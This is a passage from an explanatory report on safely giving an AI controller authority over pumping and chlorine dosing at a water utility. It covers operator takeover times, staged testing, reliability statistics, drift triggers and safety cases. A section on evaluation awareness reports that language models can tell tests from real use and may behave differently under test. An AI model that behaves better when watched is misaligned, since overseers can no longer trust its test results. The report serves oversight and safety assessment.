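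A second person would have to start work by minute 20, 10 minutes after the alarm, which someone asleep at home could rarely do. A person on call may be enough to help run both works by hand through a long outage, but this fault requires someone on site.

The margin is thin even with a single works. If the company measured the 40 minutes with operators who already knew the state of the plant, and a surprised operator needs another 15 minutes to understand that state, containment comes at minute 65.

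The company could also have the operator stop the water before correcting the doses. If a hard-wired switch in the control room closed the valves on both mains, the operator could hold back the water from both works within a few minutes, then correct the doses one at a time while the tanks supplied customers. This plan requires valves that close gently and that staff test often, and an operator willing to shut off two works before being certain that anything is wrong.

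### Requirements for a safe takeover

The staffing rule follows from the budget. A company should list the faults that could strike several sites at once, and have enough people on shift to contain all of them in time. If it can't, it should shorten the work, as with the switch, or take the function away from the AI. Tired people work more slowly, so the US pipeline rule (Federal Register, 2009) combines better controller training with fatigue management.

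Alarms should show what changed. "Low chlorine, north works" leaves the operator to find the cause. "River cloudiness has tripled in 20 minutes, but the dose has not moved; same at the south works" gives most of the diagnosis, including that there are two faults. *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* recommends visually linking critical alarms to the relevant application or region of the network. Thapa and colleagues want explanations to include the limit the system has broken and the available fallbacks. An alarm should also sound when the dose drifts unusually far, even if the chlorine reading is perfect.

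Staff need to run the plant by hand regularly. Bainbridge suggested a short period in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible. The example utility could run each works by hand for two hours a week, in daytime and in calm weather, with the trips active. If six operators share the two weekly sessions, each gets a turn every three weeks. That is much less than Bainbridge proposed, so the company should check whether it is enough. A simulator is better for practising storms and floods, because mistakes on the live plant could affect customers' water.

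Regular manual running keeps operators' manual skills in practice, but they know when it will happen. Unannounced drills test how they respond to faults they don't expect. These drills should include the same fault at both works, and cases where the AI's advice is wrong. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a system's failure rate makes operators stop trusting it, so the company should simulate the fault on a training display and tell the operator immediately afterwards that it was a drill. A colleague has to watch the real plant during the drill.

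Railways already have rules of this kind. US regulations for fully automatic trains, reproduced by FindLaw, require training that maintains the driver's skills and includes failures that return the train to fully manual operation. FindLaw's *Training specific to control office personnel* requires control-office staff to practise for a failure of the train control system through periodic exercises or simulations, and to be tested on whether they can still run trains safely.

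Operators must be free to disconnect the AI without a penalty. If managers judge the night shift by its electricity bill, or demand a written justification by morning, operators will wait for more certainty than they have time to get. Disconnecting should take one action, with any written explanation left until later. Managers should still track how often operators disconnect the AI, because frequent disconnections may point to a bad controller or to operators who do not trust it. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators switched to manual on the night shift unless management was there. The fallback must also be ready, because disconnecting at the wrong moment can drain the tanks.

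The company should record how long each takeover takes in drills and manual running, from the start of the fault to confirmed containment. The slowest times matter most, because if the average is 40 minutes but one takeover in ten exceeds 50, the operator will be too late in one out of ten single-works faults. Even after 20 drills with no late takeover, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. A company should therefore be wary of treating its operator as a protection layer that fails only once in 100 demands.

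### What this costs

These measures could use up the savings that justified the controller. Suppose the utility's pumps use 20 megawatt-hours of electricity a day at £150 per megawatt-hour, which comes to about £1.1 million a year. If the controller saves 10%, about as much as the learned controllers saved in the two building trials, the utility saves about £110,000 a year. Covering one extra eight-hour post every night takes about 1.8 employees at £60,000 each including overheads, which costs about £108,000 a year. The prices are illustrative.

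| Item | Pounds a year |
|---|---|
| Electricity saved by the controller | +110,000 |
| Second operator on site every night | −110,000 |
| Savings lost during manual running | −1,300 |
| Monthly drill with two extra staff for a shift | −7,200 |
| Balance | −8,500 |

The second operator is the main expense. Practice costs little, so a company has little excuse for skipping it to save money. Disconnecting the AI unnecessarily also costs little, about £300 in lost savings for a full day.

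Almost all of the £110,000 in savings comes from the pumps, but chlorine dosing causes the short deadline. If the utility gives the AI only the pump schedules and leaves dosing to conventional automation, it keeps those savings and avoids one cause of simultaneous dosing faults. AI dosing would have to improve the water enough to justify either the second operator or the valves and switch.

The comparison is slightly biased against the AI, because conventional dosing can also fail at both works in a storm, and a second operator would help with burst mains, illness and other night-time problems. A company that already needs a second operator should attribute only part of the cost of employing them to the controller.

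## Testing and handing over authority in steps

The example utility has designed its limits, fallback and night shift, but it still has to test the controller without experimenting on its customers. CISA advises companies to start with quick, rough tests, then use realistic equipment that is not in service, and only then put an AI system into production. The utility can then expand the system's authority in steps too, making six stages in all.

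| Stage | Question it answers | Start when | Finish when | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Does the controller cope with the situations engineers can describe? | The simulator reproduces plant records that its builders have not seen | The controller passes every case from the hazard analysis, many times over | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Real control hardware, simulated plant | Do the limits and fallbacks work on the actual equipment? | The supplier has frozen the software version | Every deliberate fault leads to the right fallback in time | How real water and worn pumps behave |
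| Shadow mode | What would the controller do with live data? | Live data reach the controller, and its commands cannot reach the plant | A full year has passed and engineers can explain every serious disagreement | How the plant would have responded |
| Recommendations | Does the advice help, and can operators spot bad advice? | Operators can check the advice by other means | Operators reject the bad advice planted in drills | How the controller performs at full speed |
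| Action after a veto period | Can staff stop a bad action in time? | Operators have practised vetoes and takeovers | Staff stop the bad actions planted in drills | What happens when nobody is watching |
| Action alone within narrow limits | Does the service stay safe without approval? | Trips, fallback and takeover have passed recent tests | Never; the limits widen in steps and the checks continue | How often rare disasters occur |

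### Tests away from customers

Engineers can try to break the controller in a simulator, which is cheap to run and where failures do no harm. They first need to check that the simulator behaves like the plant. They can hold back a few months of records from the people who build it, feed in the real demand, weather and pump commands from those months, and compare the simulated readings with the real ones. A simulator may predict tank levels accurately but get chlorine wrong, because chlorine depends on what the river carries in. The company could then use it to test pump schedules, but it would be a poor test of chlorine dosing.

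At the next stage, engineers set up the real local controllers and gateway on a bench and feed them signals from the simulated plant. They freeze a probe's reading, delay a message by ten minutes, request ten times the maximum dose and cut the AI's power in the middle of a command. CISA notes that virtual controllers can speed up testing where physical effects don't need modelling, but tests with them may not show that a real controller takes four minutes to restart.

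In shadow mode, the existing automation still runs the plant, so every five minutes the controller starts from conditions that its own commands did not produce. If the plant followed the controller's schedules and they supplied 5% less water than customers used, the tanks would lose 2 million litres a day, a tenth of their capacity. Shadow mode can't show whether the controller would correct the falling level, because the existing automation keeps the tanks full. The company can test this for pumping by running a simulated set of tanks on live demand and the controller's own commands, but there is no equally simple model for chlorine.

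### From advice to action

Nobody can review a new recommendation every five minutes, so at the fourth stage the operator might get one pumping plan each evening and one chlorine target each shift. The system that will eventually act alone is faster than this, so the five-minute version should keep running in shadow mode at the same time.

The share of recommendations that operators accept is a poor measure of success. If they accept 99%, the advice may be excellent or they may have stopped reading it. Planting bad advice on a training display, as in the takeover drills, helps show which is true.

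The veto stage has a similar problem. Suppose the controller publishes its plan for the next hour and starts carrying it out after ten minutes unless the operator objects. An operator who doesn't object may agree with the plan, or may be out at the other works. If operators in drills stop only 12 of 20 bad plans, the company should not count the veto as protection, even if it has seen few bad plans in service.

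The software can then start acting alone where mistakes are easiest to correct, such as pumping at one works on weekdays during the day, with at least 14 million litres in the tanks.

If the first two stages take five months, shadow mode a year and the next two stages six months each, the software first acts alone after 29 months. A company that started in January 2027 would reach that point in June 2029. It would then have about a year and a half of experience by the end of 2030, the deadline in the draft adoption goal. A government that sets an earlier deadline is in effect asking companies to skip stages.

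### Why accuracy is not safety

A supplier may report that its controller makes the right decision 99.9% of the time. At 288 decisions a day, the controller would still make about 105 wrong decisions a year, and no one can tell from the accuracy figure which ones they are.

Suppose one controller makes 105 mistakes, scattered across the year, and each runs a pump slightly too fast for five minutes. The company loses a little electricity. A second controller makes only 12 mistakes, so it is 99.99% accurate, but all 12 fall in the same hour of a storm and keep the chlorine dose too low. One water treatment works treats more than 800,000 litres in an hour. The second controller is far more dangerous, even though it makes fewer mistakes.

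Average scores hide dangerous commands because most decisions are easy. On a dry night, the right decision is usually to change nothing, so a controller that never reacted to anything could score well. The company should count the commands that could have led to harm, report them separately for storms, burst pipes and equipment failures, and record how long each run of bad commands lasted.

### Getting it right every time

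Language models add a further difficulty because they may answer a question correctly once and fail it the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On average, they answered all four variants correctly four times each in only 85.8% of the groups.

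Small differences between agents on single tries became much larger when every answer had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the first measure and 29.4 points behind on the second. A utility that chose an agent by its single-try score would have thought the two were close.

Across the 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and about half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. Consistent errors are easier to deal with, since engineers can find those cases and stop the agent from handling them. An agent that makes intermittent errors can pass an acceptance test and fail the same case a month later. Engineers therefore need to run each test case repeatedly and with small changes, such as a different pump number or the same facts in another order.

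The models also tended to fail on the same questions. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although they came from three companies. A second model used to check the first may therefore miss the same errors.

The percentages do not apply to a waterworks. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly, most of the wrong answers involved reading images, and the models had no tools. A controller that outputs two numbers may also give the same output every time it receives the same input. The study is most relevant to agents that would write schedules, read maintenance notes or diagnose alarms.

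### How much a clean record proves

Even a controller that has never caused harm may be less safe than the company needs. Suppose hazardous events occur at random, at a constant average rate of *r* a year. The chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−rT). If that chance is 5%, a controller this bad would have revealed itself 19 times out of 20, so a clean record rules out the rate *r* with 95% confidence:

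e^(−rT) = 0.05, so rT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and T ≈ 3/r

The example utility's target is one event in 100 years, or r = 0.01. It would need 300 years without an event to show that it meets the target.

Two papers from 1993 made this problem well known. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years.

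Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record says about the future. For an observer who starts with no other knowledge, the chance that a system which has run for *t₀* without failure will run for a further *t* is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After three years without a failure, the chance of another three without one is one half, and the chance of another 100 is about 3%. An observer can be more confident only with other evidence, such as a proof or a long record with a very similar system. Littlewood and Strigini found that most of the confidence has to come from this other evidence. In one of their examples, a test of 1,000 hours could support a claim of a million hours only for someone who already more or less believed it.

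Aviation often requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The utility's target is more than 1,000 times looser, but one company still cannot demonstrate that it meets the target from its operating record alone. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while acknowledging how difficult it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability that way.

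### A claim that a company can test

An independent trip lets the utility set a less strict safety requirement for the controller. If the trip fails in only one of every 100 dangerous situations, the controller may create one such situation a year and the utility still meets its target. Showing that the controller stays within that limit takes only three years of operation without a dangerous situation. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends the same division for cars, pairing the learned system with a conventional safety system that engineers can verify rigorously.

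The controller has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One that created a dangerous demand once a year on average would have only a 5% chance of getting through three years without one, compared with 74% for a controller that averaged one every ten years. A company that wants to tolerate one demand during the test must plan for about 4.7 years from the start, because a test with one demand is weaker evidence than a clean test of the same length.

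If a demand does occur and engineers fix its cause, the repaired controller is new software, so its record starts again. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can introduce a new fault, with no upper limit on how much worse it makes the system. The company should still make the fix, then treat the old record as encouraging but no longer as proof.

### Pooling records and simulating centuries

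Fifty utilities with the same controller accumulate 50 years of operation every year, so together they could reach 300 years in six. Their operating time can be combined only if they all run the same software in comparable conditions.

The software condition is hard to meet. If the supplier issues a new version every six months, each version gets only 25 years of combined operation. That rules out a rate above about one event every eight years, which is far from the target.

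The 50 waterworks also differ from one another. Suppose 49 draw from calm reservoirs and one from a river that turns muddy within an hour. The river plant contributes only six of the 300 years of operation. If most of the danger is there, its own record can only rule out rates above one event every two years. Fifty utilities in the same region may also meet the same storm on the same night, which is closer to one test than to 50. The pool would collect three years of operation in 22 days, but those days might all be dry, so the pooled trial needs to run for at least a year to cover the seasons.

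Simulation may be faster. Three hundred years contain about 31.5 million rounds of decisions, which a computer could simulate in 36 days if each took a tenth of a second. Butler and Finelli accepted that this could work for slow systems. In their example, a test that would take over a million years for software receiving ten inputs a second takes 1.3 years for software receiving one a day. But they warned that slow systems usually need more computing for each input, and that someone has to decide whether each answer was right.

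By 2011, fast computers had made very long simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argued in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the method for judging the answers can be trusted. For example, a 300-year test on a simulator built from ten years of river records might replay the same ten years 30 times.

Such doubts can outweigh the result itself, as Strigini (2025) illustrates with a short calculation. Suppose a simulation supports a rate of one event in 1,000 years, ten times better than the utility's target. Engineers are 90% sure that the simulation is sound. If it isn't, they think the rate could be one event in ten years. The overall rate is then:

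0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109 a year

That is about one event in 92 years, which misses the target. Another thousand simulated years would barely change this estimate, but checking the simulator against a real storm would change it much more.

### Looking for rare failures

Ordinary operation contains few emergencies, so testers have to create them. Stress scenarios combine difficulties that rarely coincide, such as a flood, a failed pump and peak demand. In fault injection, testers deliberately break equipment or corrupt data. They can also replay past emergencies, from this utility or another, to see how the controller would have responded. The company should keep some of these emergencies secret from the supplier, who might otherwise train the controller on them.

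A replay of recorded data loses realism once the controller does something different from what the operators did. If the operators cut the flow at 2 am and the controller would not have, the readings recorded after 2 am don't show how the plant would have behaved under the controller. Engineers then have to continue the test with a simulator.

Passing a severe test is also weaker evidence of reliability for software than for a bridge. A bridge that holds twice its normal load will very probably hold the normal load. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the same inference does not work for software, because software tends to fail on particular combinations of events rather than under the heaviest load. They therefore regard stress testing as a good way to find faults but a poor way to estimate how often the system will fail. For example, both of NATS's computers stopped because of a duplicated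 waypoint code in one valid flight plan, not because of heavy traffic.

Estimating the probability of failure separately for each situation gives a less misleading result. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components, does this. If the example utility meets ten storms in a year and the controller handles them all, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% per storm, at 95% confidence. The 355 calm days do not lower that limit. A company could use conventional automation during storms until it has data from many more of them, real or convincingly replayed.

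### When a system behaves differently under test

All of this assumes that the software will behave in service as it does in tests, which is in doubt for language models. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than usual, or it may behave worse because actions in a simulation have no consequences.

There is good evidence that models can tell tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal states of all six models examined differed between test prompts and real ones. It also describes an outside evaluator who declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reproduced evaluation awareness in 37 open models.

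It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A utility should therefore treat its test results as evidence but not rely on them alone.

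A controller that outputs only numbers is unlikely to have a concept of a test, but its behavior can still depend on something that differs between the test and the plant. It may have learned a quirk of its simulator, like the grid controller that kept lines disconnected to prevent attacks. The software can also detect a difference between shadow mode and service, because in shadow mode the pumps never follow its commands.

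The company can check for this. It records a week of live operation, feeds the same inputs to a copy on the test bench, and compares the two sets of commands. If the controller contains no randomness, the commands should be identical, and any difference means that the controller depends on something the engineers have overlooked, such as the computer's clock. If the controller does include randomness, the company needs to run the test many times and compare how often each action occurs. The trip and the command limits work the same way in either case, which is a good reason not to base their design on test results.

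### Watching for drift

The plant and the river keep changing after the controller enters service. CISA recommends logging the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of people and other machines, and setting safe operating bounds that reveal drift. At the example utility, the operator and the controller can both change a dose, so the separate identity lets an investigator see which of them did.

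The company can monitor the incoming water for conditions outside the tested range, the controller for unusual commands, and the service for worse results. It should also count how often the limits or the checker stop a command, because harm is too rare to reveal a trend. A rise from two stopped commands a month to two a day would show that something has changed.

Slow drift is easier to detect in averages than in single readings. In the earlier example, a faulty probe caused the chlorine dose to fall by 0.02 milligrams per litre each week. Suppose the dose normally varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an alarm sounds at three standard deviations. The drift alone would take 15 weeks to move a daily figure that far. If the daily variations are independent, a weekly average has a standard deviation of only about 0.04, so the same rule would detect the drift in the seventh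 week. By then the water would contain about 0.36 milligrams per litre while the screen showed 0.5. Hand samples every few days would reveal the problem sooner, so the statistical alarm should be a backup to them.

### Retesting after an update

Even an update that the supplier describes as minor can change the controller's behaviour everywhere at once. The company should replay the past year's data through the new version, examine every large difference from the old one, repeat the bench tests, and run the new version in shadow mode while the old one stays in control. If a security patch cannot wait, the company should return to conventional automation for a few weeks while it completes these tests.

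Retesting each new version limits how often a supplier can usefully issue updates. If retesting takes three months and a new version arrives every month, the utility will never catch up, but it could manage two updates a year.

Discarding all the old evidence after every change is wasteful, but keeping all of it is risky. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much evidence still counts when a driverless car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city with the same software. There, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones, and even that assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. A waterworks going from a dry summer into the autumn storms could not make that assumption. The paper leaves software updates to future work, so a utility has no ready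 formula for how much of its record still counts after a new version is installed.

A supplier with 100 customers should also release each version to a few of them first. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose extending a new system's use gradually, so that the early risk stays small and safe operation justifies each further extension. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes this approach as predicting safety only over a limited future period. By the formula from Littlewood and Strigini, nine months without a failure give a 90% chance that the tenth will also be free of failures, which is a reasonable basis for renewing a permission for a month but not for granting it for ten years.

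### Earning and losing authority

Under graduated autonomy, software gets each new permission only if its record in service justifies it. At the example utility, the controller might start with daytime pumping at one works, then take on night pumping, both works, lower tank levels, and finally a narrow range of chlorine doses.

Each step needs its own evidence. A year of pumping with nearly full tanks is little evidence of how the controller will perform with half-full ones, because it has never had to recover from a shortage. The company should set the conditions for the next step before the current one begins. Otherwise, managers who like the lower electricity bills may decide that whatever record they have is good enough.

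Some uncertainty will remain at every step. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, argue that the resulting risk may be tolerable if feedback from operation reduces the uncertainty aggressively. That depends on the company looking for near misses and acting on them. As an alternative, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) suggest accepting a less strict safety requirement early in a system's life. They describe this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, so a water company should not make it for its customers without telling them.

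Authority should fall faster than it rises. To set the thresholds that CISA recommends for going back to non-AI systems, the example utility could write down triggers like these, with illustrative numbers:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Incoming water leaves the tested range | Dosing returns to conventional automation immediately |
| A trip acts because of the controller | The AI loses control of that works until engineers find the cause |
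| The limits or checker stop more than five commands in a day | The AI may only recommend |
| Weekly chlorine use departs from the forecast | Staff take a hand sample within an hour; if it disagrees with the probe, dosing returns to conventional automation |
| Logs are missing for more than 15 minutes | The AI may only recommend until logging works |
| Operators miss the time limit in a takeover drill | The AI loses its night-time authority |
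| The supplier reports a dangerous fault at another utility | The AI may only recommend, after a gradual changeover |
| The supplier changes the model | The new version starts in shadow mode |

Software can apply the fast triggers, as long as it is separate from the AI. The document should name the person on shift who acts on the slower ones, so that nobody has to call a meeting first. Every response must leave the plant in a state that conventional automation can handle.

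If each of the eight triggers has a 1% chance of a false alarm in any week, the company should expect about four false alarms a year. If each one puts pumping back on conventional automation for three days, at about £300 a day in lost savings, the total cost is £3,600 a year, or roughly 3% of what the controller saves. The company can afford that, so it has little reason to loosen the triggers just because most alarms turn out to be harmless.

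## Making and judging the safety case

The example utility now has hazard tables, test results, drill timings and a list of triggers for taking authority away from the controller. Someone outside the project still has to decide whether these justify letting the controller act alone. A safety case helps by organizing this material into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, evidence is a record relevant to the claim, and an argument explains why the record supports the claim.

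The utility's top claim might be "Version 3 of the controller may set pump schedules and chlorine doses at both works without approval, within the stated limits, and will cause at most one hazardous event in 100 years." An assessor can look for evidence against this claim because it specifies a version, a use, a place and a rate, whereas "the controller is safe" is too vague to test in this way.

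| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers have found the hazards | Hazard tables for each works; incident reports from other users | A near miss that matches no row in the tables |
| The limits hold | Bench tests with deliberate faults; valve tests; the proof for the tanks | The trip and the controller share a probe or power supply |
| People can take over in time | Timings from unannounced drills | The slowest takeover lasts longer than the time until harm |
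| The company controls changes | Version records; replays of past data on each new version | The supplier can alter the model without telling the utility |

Engineers call the entries in the last column defeaters. A single defeater can invalidate a claim, no matter how much evidence supports it. At the example utility, the third claim is already false, because one operator cannot contain a dosing fault at both works in time.

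Smaller doubts add up. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of the four claims, the chance that all four are true could be as low as 80%.

### A weak argument and its repair

Suppose the supplier built its dosing model from 300 days of records, taken every five minutes, for a total of 86,400. It set aside a random fifth of the records for testing, and the model predicted the chlorine level accurately in 99% of them. The utility writes, "The model is accurate on data it has never seen, so it will dose correctly."

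The test was much easier than it sounds. Chlorine levels change little in five minutes, and about 96% of the test records have a neighbour five minutes earlier or later in the training data, so the model could do well by roughly memorising that neighbour. The test data also have the same gaps as the training data. If no flood occurred in those 300 days, the test contains no flood. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for ONR by the British safety consultancy Adelard, warns that a test set taken from the same data cannot reveal such gaps.

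The utility can repair the argument by claiming less: "While the river's cloudiness stays within the tested range, the controller keeps chlorine within legal limits. Outside that range, conventional dosing takes over within five minutes." To support the first sentence, engineers test the model on whole weeks of data that the supplier never saw and compare its results with hand samples. For the second, they test how the real equipment responds to flood conditions, a frozen cloudiness reading and no reading at all. The utility still needs the independent trip because ammonia from farmland could use up chlorine without making the river cloudy.

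### Safety integrity levels

*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) summarises the electronic safety standard IEC 61508 as a safety lifecycle with a probabilistic approach to failure. Engineers work out how much a safety function must reduce a risk, then assign the function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Level | Chance of failure, if it acts on demand | Average time between dangerous failures, if it works continuously |
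|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 11 to 110 years |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 110 to 1,100 years |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

Without a trip, the utility's target of one event in 100 years would make the controller itself a safety function at safety integrity level (SIL) 1. With a trip that fails once in 100 demands, at the strict end of SIL 1, the controller can create one dangerous situation a year and the utility will still meet its target. The standard lets a company claim up to about 11 years between dangerous failures for an ordinary control system with no SIL. The utility claims only one year, so its controller needs no SIL, provided that the trip is separate and independent.

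The utility still has to support the once-a-year figure. Kindermann (2025), who heads functional safety at a sensor manufacturer, reports in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* that some people want only light regulation below level 1. He has misgivings about developers who feed data into a system and "cheer if it showed nice behaviour", and suggests asking them for managed requirements, controlled versions and solid proof that the concept works, which is sensible advice for the utility too.

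The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition. Voting on one part of the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). IEC says the new software part will clarify the requirements on formal methods. This may help companies that want to use a proof like the one for the tanks.

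### Where learned systems fit badly

A SIL involves more than a failure rate. Software does not wear out, so developers have to keep mistakes out of it by following set practices, from written requirements to tested code. Adelard explains why these practices work badly for learned models:

- Developers often use machine learning because nobody can write down the right output for every input. The training data then serve as the specification, and nobody can list everything that would count as a failure.
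- No line of code corresponds to "raise the dose before storm water arrives", so a reviewer cannot check how the developers met that requirement.
- Engineers test ordinary software near its boundaries, such as just above and below a tank's minimum level, and can predict what it does in between. A learned model may fail far from any boundary.
- Retraining a model to correct one error may introduce others elsewhere.

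British nuclear companies have to justify safety software by showing that they developed it well and by having independent people check it. Both justifications are weaker for learned models, because good practice in developing them is still unsettled and the independent checkers can do little except test the model from outside.

Adelard concludes that, except in the simplest applications, nobody can currently show that an AI component is as reliable as conventional software. More accurate models alone would not solve this, because the component would still lack a specification. Adelard also advises against relying on a model's own confidence score. Google's cooling system uses this kind of score to discard actions.

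A company may still be able to justify using AI if the rest of the system can tolerate its failures and the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The utility can make that argument for its pumps, but not yet for chlorine dosing, where AI has no proven benefit.

### Standards and methods written for AI

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, is a technical report, so it offers guidance rather than requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI that runs equipment protected by a conventional safety function, and AI used to design safety functions. The example utility's controller belongs to the second group. If the supplier put a learned model inside the trip, it would belong to the first, and the utility would have a much harder safety case to make.

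TS 22440, the technical specification that will succeed TR 5469, will contain requirements. Companies will have to use it with existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, so it will not replace IEC 61508. The third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to the record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. A buyer who hears that a product "complies with TS 22440" should ask which draft the supplier means.

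UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products (third edition, 2023), makes the safety case its central requirement. It lists many topics that developers must address but sets no threshold for acceptable risk. Developers must also have indicators that show when a claim in the safety case has stopped being true in service. The utility's count of commands stopped by the checker could be one such indicator. The standard is used mainly for driverless vehicles, so a water company would have to add its own topics, such as river conditions.

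The University of York's AMLAS method covers the part of a safety case about a learned component. Developers produce a piece of the argument and its evidence at each of six stages, which are scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At the data stage, they would have to justify using data from 300 days without a flood. York's SACE method covers a whole autonomous system in its surroundings, and its BIG argument (2025) combines such pieces with an ethical argument and extends to general-purpose AI. These methods help developers see where they lack evidence, but an assessor still has to judge how much evidence is enough.

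### What regulators have tried

In 2024 ONR reported that no civil nuclear site in Britain used AI for critical safety or security functions. It has since run a regulatory sandbox, in which companies and regulators explore a new technology before anyone applies for permission to use it. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes seven months of work with four nuclear companies. The participants wrote mock safety cases around three claims, namely that the requirements are well enough defined, that the system meets them at first, and that it will continue to meet them.

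One proposed system would inspect radiographs of welds. A radiographer would review every weld it flagged but only occasionally check the ones it cleared. The target is to detect 90% of serious defects, with 95% confidence. Finding all 29 defects in a test would be enough, because a system that detected only 90% of defects would have less than a 5% chance of finding all 29 (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). A system that meets the target could still miss one serious defect in ten, and a person would rarely look at those welds again, so other safeguards would have to prevent a leak. The developers trained and tested the models only on images of defects, so their tests could not measure how often the system would reject a good weld.

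Another system would pick out the more radioactive items from mixed waste. It currently detects about 80% of them, whereas the existing manual process sends nothing to the wrong place. A gamma detector without AI would check the items the AI picks out. If the detector checks only those items, it will not catch the ones the AI misses.

ONR found no fundamental reason such uses would be incompatible with existing rules. The result is modest because the systems analyse images and do not keep learning in service, which makes them very different from a controller that adjusts a plant every five minutes. ONR also says the findings are not a formal regulatory position.

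ONR wants companies to assess each update and decide how much retesting it needs, while Adelard expects almost any change to the training process to require complete retesting. Adelard's advice is safer for a retrained chlorine-dosing model, since nobody can predict which doses will change. ONR's approach suits smaller changes, such as a new screen layout.

Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) recommends developing ways to assess systems with "limited control" before tackling full autonomy. It rates risk by how much a failure affects safety and whether anyone would detect it. On that scale, the utility's pump errors are low risk because they show up in the tank levels, while a wrong chlorine dose that a drifting probe hides is high risk. Adelard expects AI in nuclear control rooms to become justifiable only in the long term, three to ten years from now.

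Other countries are doing similar work. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency used a mock safety case to study AI that monitors nuclear plants in real time, according to *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026).

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in May 2025 (Ofgem, *Artificial intelligence*). It has also held guided discussions in which companies compare real or hypothetical uses of AI with the rules (Ofgem, *AI Reg Lab*, 2026). The July 2026 session was partly about investment decisions. *Ofgem AI Reg Lab*, a summary by the trade association AMO, concludes that AI should support human decisions rather than replace them.

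Ofgem's next step is a technical sandbox, where companies will test AI with agreed data and criteria. *AI technical sandbox* gives late autumn 2026 as the target for starting a 12-month pilot. Tests will run away from live systems, and taking part will not count as approval (Ofgem, 2026). The sandbox could therefore support the simulation and bench stages of testing, but a company would still need evidence from its own plant.

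Railways have used safety cases and outside assessors for much longer. Under EU rules, an independent body must assess how a railway company has managed the risks of a significant change. The company can follow recognised codes of practice, compare the change with a similar system already accepted as safe, or estimate the risk directly. Developers of a driverless metro with conventional signalling can often rely on codes and comparisons. Few codes or comparable systems exist for a learned system that detects obstacles on open track, so its developers depend more on risk estimates, which are harder to support.

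### Criticisms of safety cases

People who write a safety case usually want to show that the system is safe, so they tend to notice evidence that supports this conclusion. Leveson made this objection in 2011 and argued that analysts should try to show that the system is unsafe.

The loss of a British military Nimrod aircraft in 2006 is a good example of the problem. It caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire hazards. The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. The independent adviser hired for the work approved it without reading the reports.

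Supporters of safety cases reply that whoever writes one should record defeaters and keep looking for new ones. The utility could give two engineers from another company a week to attack its case, then publish their findings. This would reduce confirmation bias, but a list of doubts can become a formality too. To prevent that, the utility should tie each claim to something it measures. For example, if operators miss the time limit in a drill, the claim that people can take over in time is false, and the controller loses its night-time authority. An assessor can also ask the night operator to explain the case. If the operator has never seen it, the case probably has little effect on how the plant runs.

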